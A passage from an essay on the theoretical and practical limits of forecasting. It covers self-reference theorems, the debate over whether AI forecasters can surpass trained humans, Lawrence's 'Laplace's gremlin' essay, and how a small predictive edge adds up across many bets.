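The paper applies the rule to the error correction that quantum computers need while they run. It argues that existing systems already satisfy the rule because they read measurements, not their own programs. Faster designs, which do not exist yet, might one day give the correcting software access to its own pending instructions, and the paper argues that its forecasts could then fail on some runs. The paper also says that a predictor may fail on one specially built experiment and still do well on nearly all ordinary ones.

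### Has forecasting already reached its ceiling?

In a 2025 essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They said that such events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to this limit.

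This argument does not use the theorems. Chance would also limit a predictor outside the universe, whether or not anyone announced a forecast. A deterministic universe would have no chance of this kind, but the same argument could be made about missing data, because a forecaster without the facts that settle an election has to treat the result as partly random.

The argument is that some forecasting error is unavoidable and that people have nearly reached the minimum. The first claim is much easier to accept, and it does not establish the second. If the available evidence supports a probability of 70% for some event, no forecaster who has only that evidence can expect an average squared error below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But nobody can observe the 70% directly. Trained humans may agree on it and still be overlooking evidence that would justify 90%, which would lower the minimum to 0.09.

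A new method gained about a day of lead time in hurricane forecasting, even though meteorologists had worked on the physics for decades. This is a reason for caution about assuming that existing forecasts already use all the available information. It does not show that election forecasts could improve in the same way, since there are far fewer past elections to learn from and voters change.

The tournament results fit the prediction so far, because the best bots have caught up with the professionals without clearly passing them. But the results would look much the same if the bots were about to go further. Astral Codex Ten, which usually disagrees with the two authors, has found no decisive answer to their argument and proposes to wait. If the bots level off near the best humans, that would support a ceiling. The blog expects a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive one a year later.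 The change between the spring and summer tournaments of 2026 was too small to support either possibility. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) has already revised his view of the bots. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

### Laplace's gremlin

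The computer scientist Neil Lawrence looks for a more general limit. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, an essay from January 2026, he calls the demon a straw man because Laplace's real point was about human ignorance, which Lawrence names "Laplace's gremlin". He divides the demon's requirements into laws, data and computation, and extends Wolfram's idea of irreducibility from computation to the other two. He asks whether a proof that any of the three is irreducible would be an impossibility theorem for intelligences like the demon, and says he does not know.

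Wolpert's first theorem already rules out a complete demon inside the universe, without the gremlin. Showing that one of the three resources is irreducible would not rule out a more limited predictor, because a fast computer can still simulate a process faster than it happens, even when the process has no shortcut, and many forecasts need only a small part of the data. Lawrence would need to show how much of each resource a given question requires, and he presents the essay as a suggestion, not a proof.

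Takács's case against the superintelligent predictor SIP9000 does rest on a diagonal argument, but its conclusion is the narrowest of these because it depends on a circuit built to contradict the machine's predictions.

### An advantage without perfection

Even if all these limits hold, a forecaster who is far from perfect can still have a large advantage over everyone else. Suppose a market prices an event at 50%, and a better forecaster can pick the winning side 55% of the time. Each $1 bet then has an expected profit of 10 cents. After 400 independent bets, the expected profit is $40, and the chance of having made a profit is about 97%. Neither a theorem that guarantees one unanswerable question nor a large amount of unavoidable noise would change this result.

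Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about speed and cost. An AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and cited 212 sources. It gave 7%, a second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. This evidence doesn't show that the AIs were better than the human, and the outcome won't be known until 2040. But a person might need hours or weeks for each question, while an AI system can cover hundreds of markets in a week, so it could gain a great deal even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that its individual forecasts will never be much better than trained people's.
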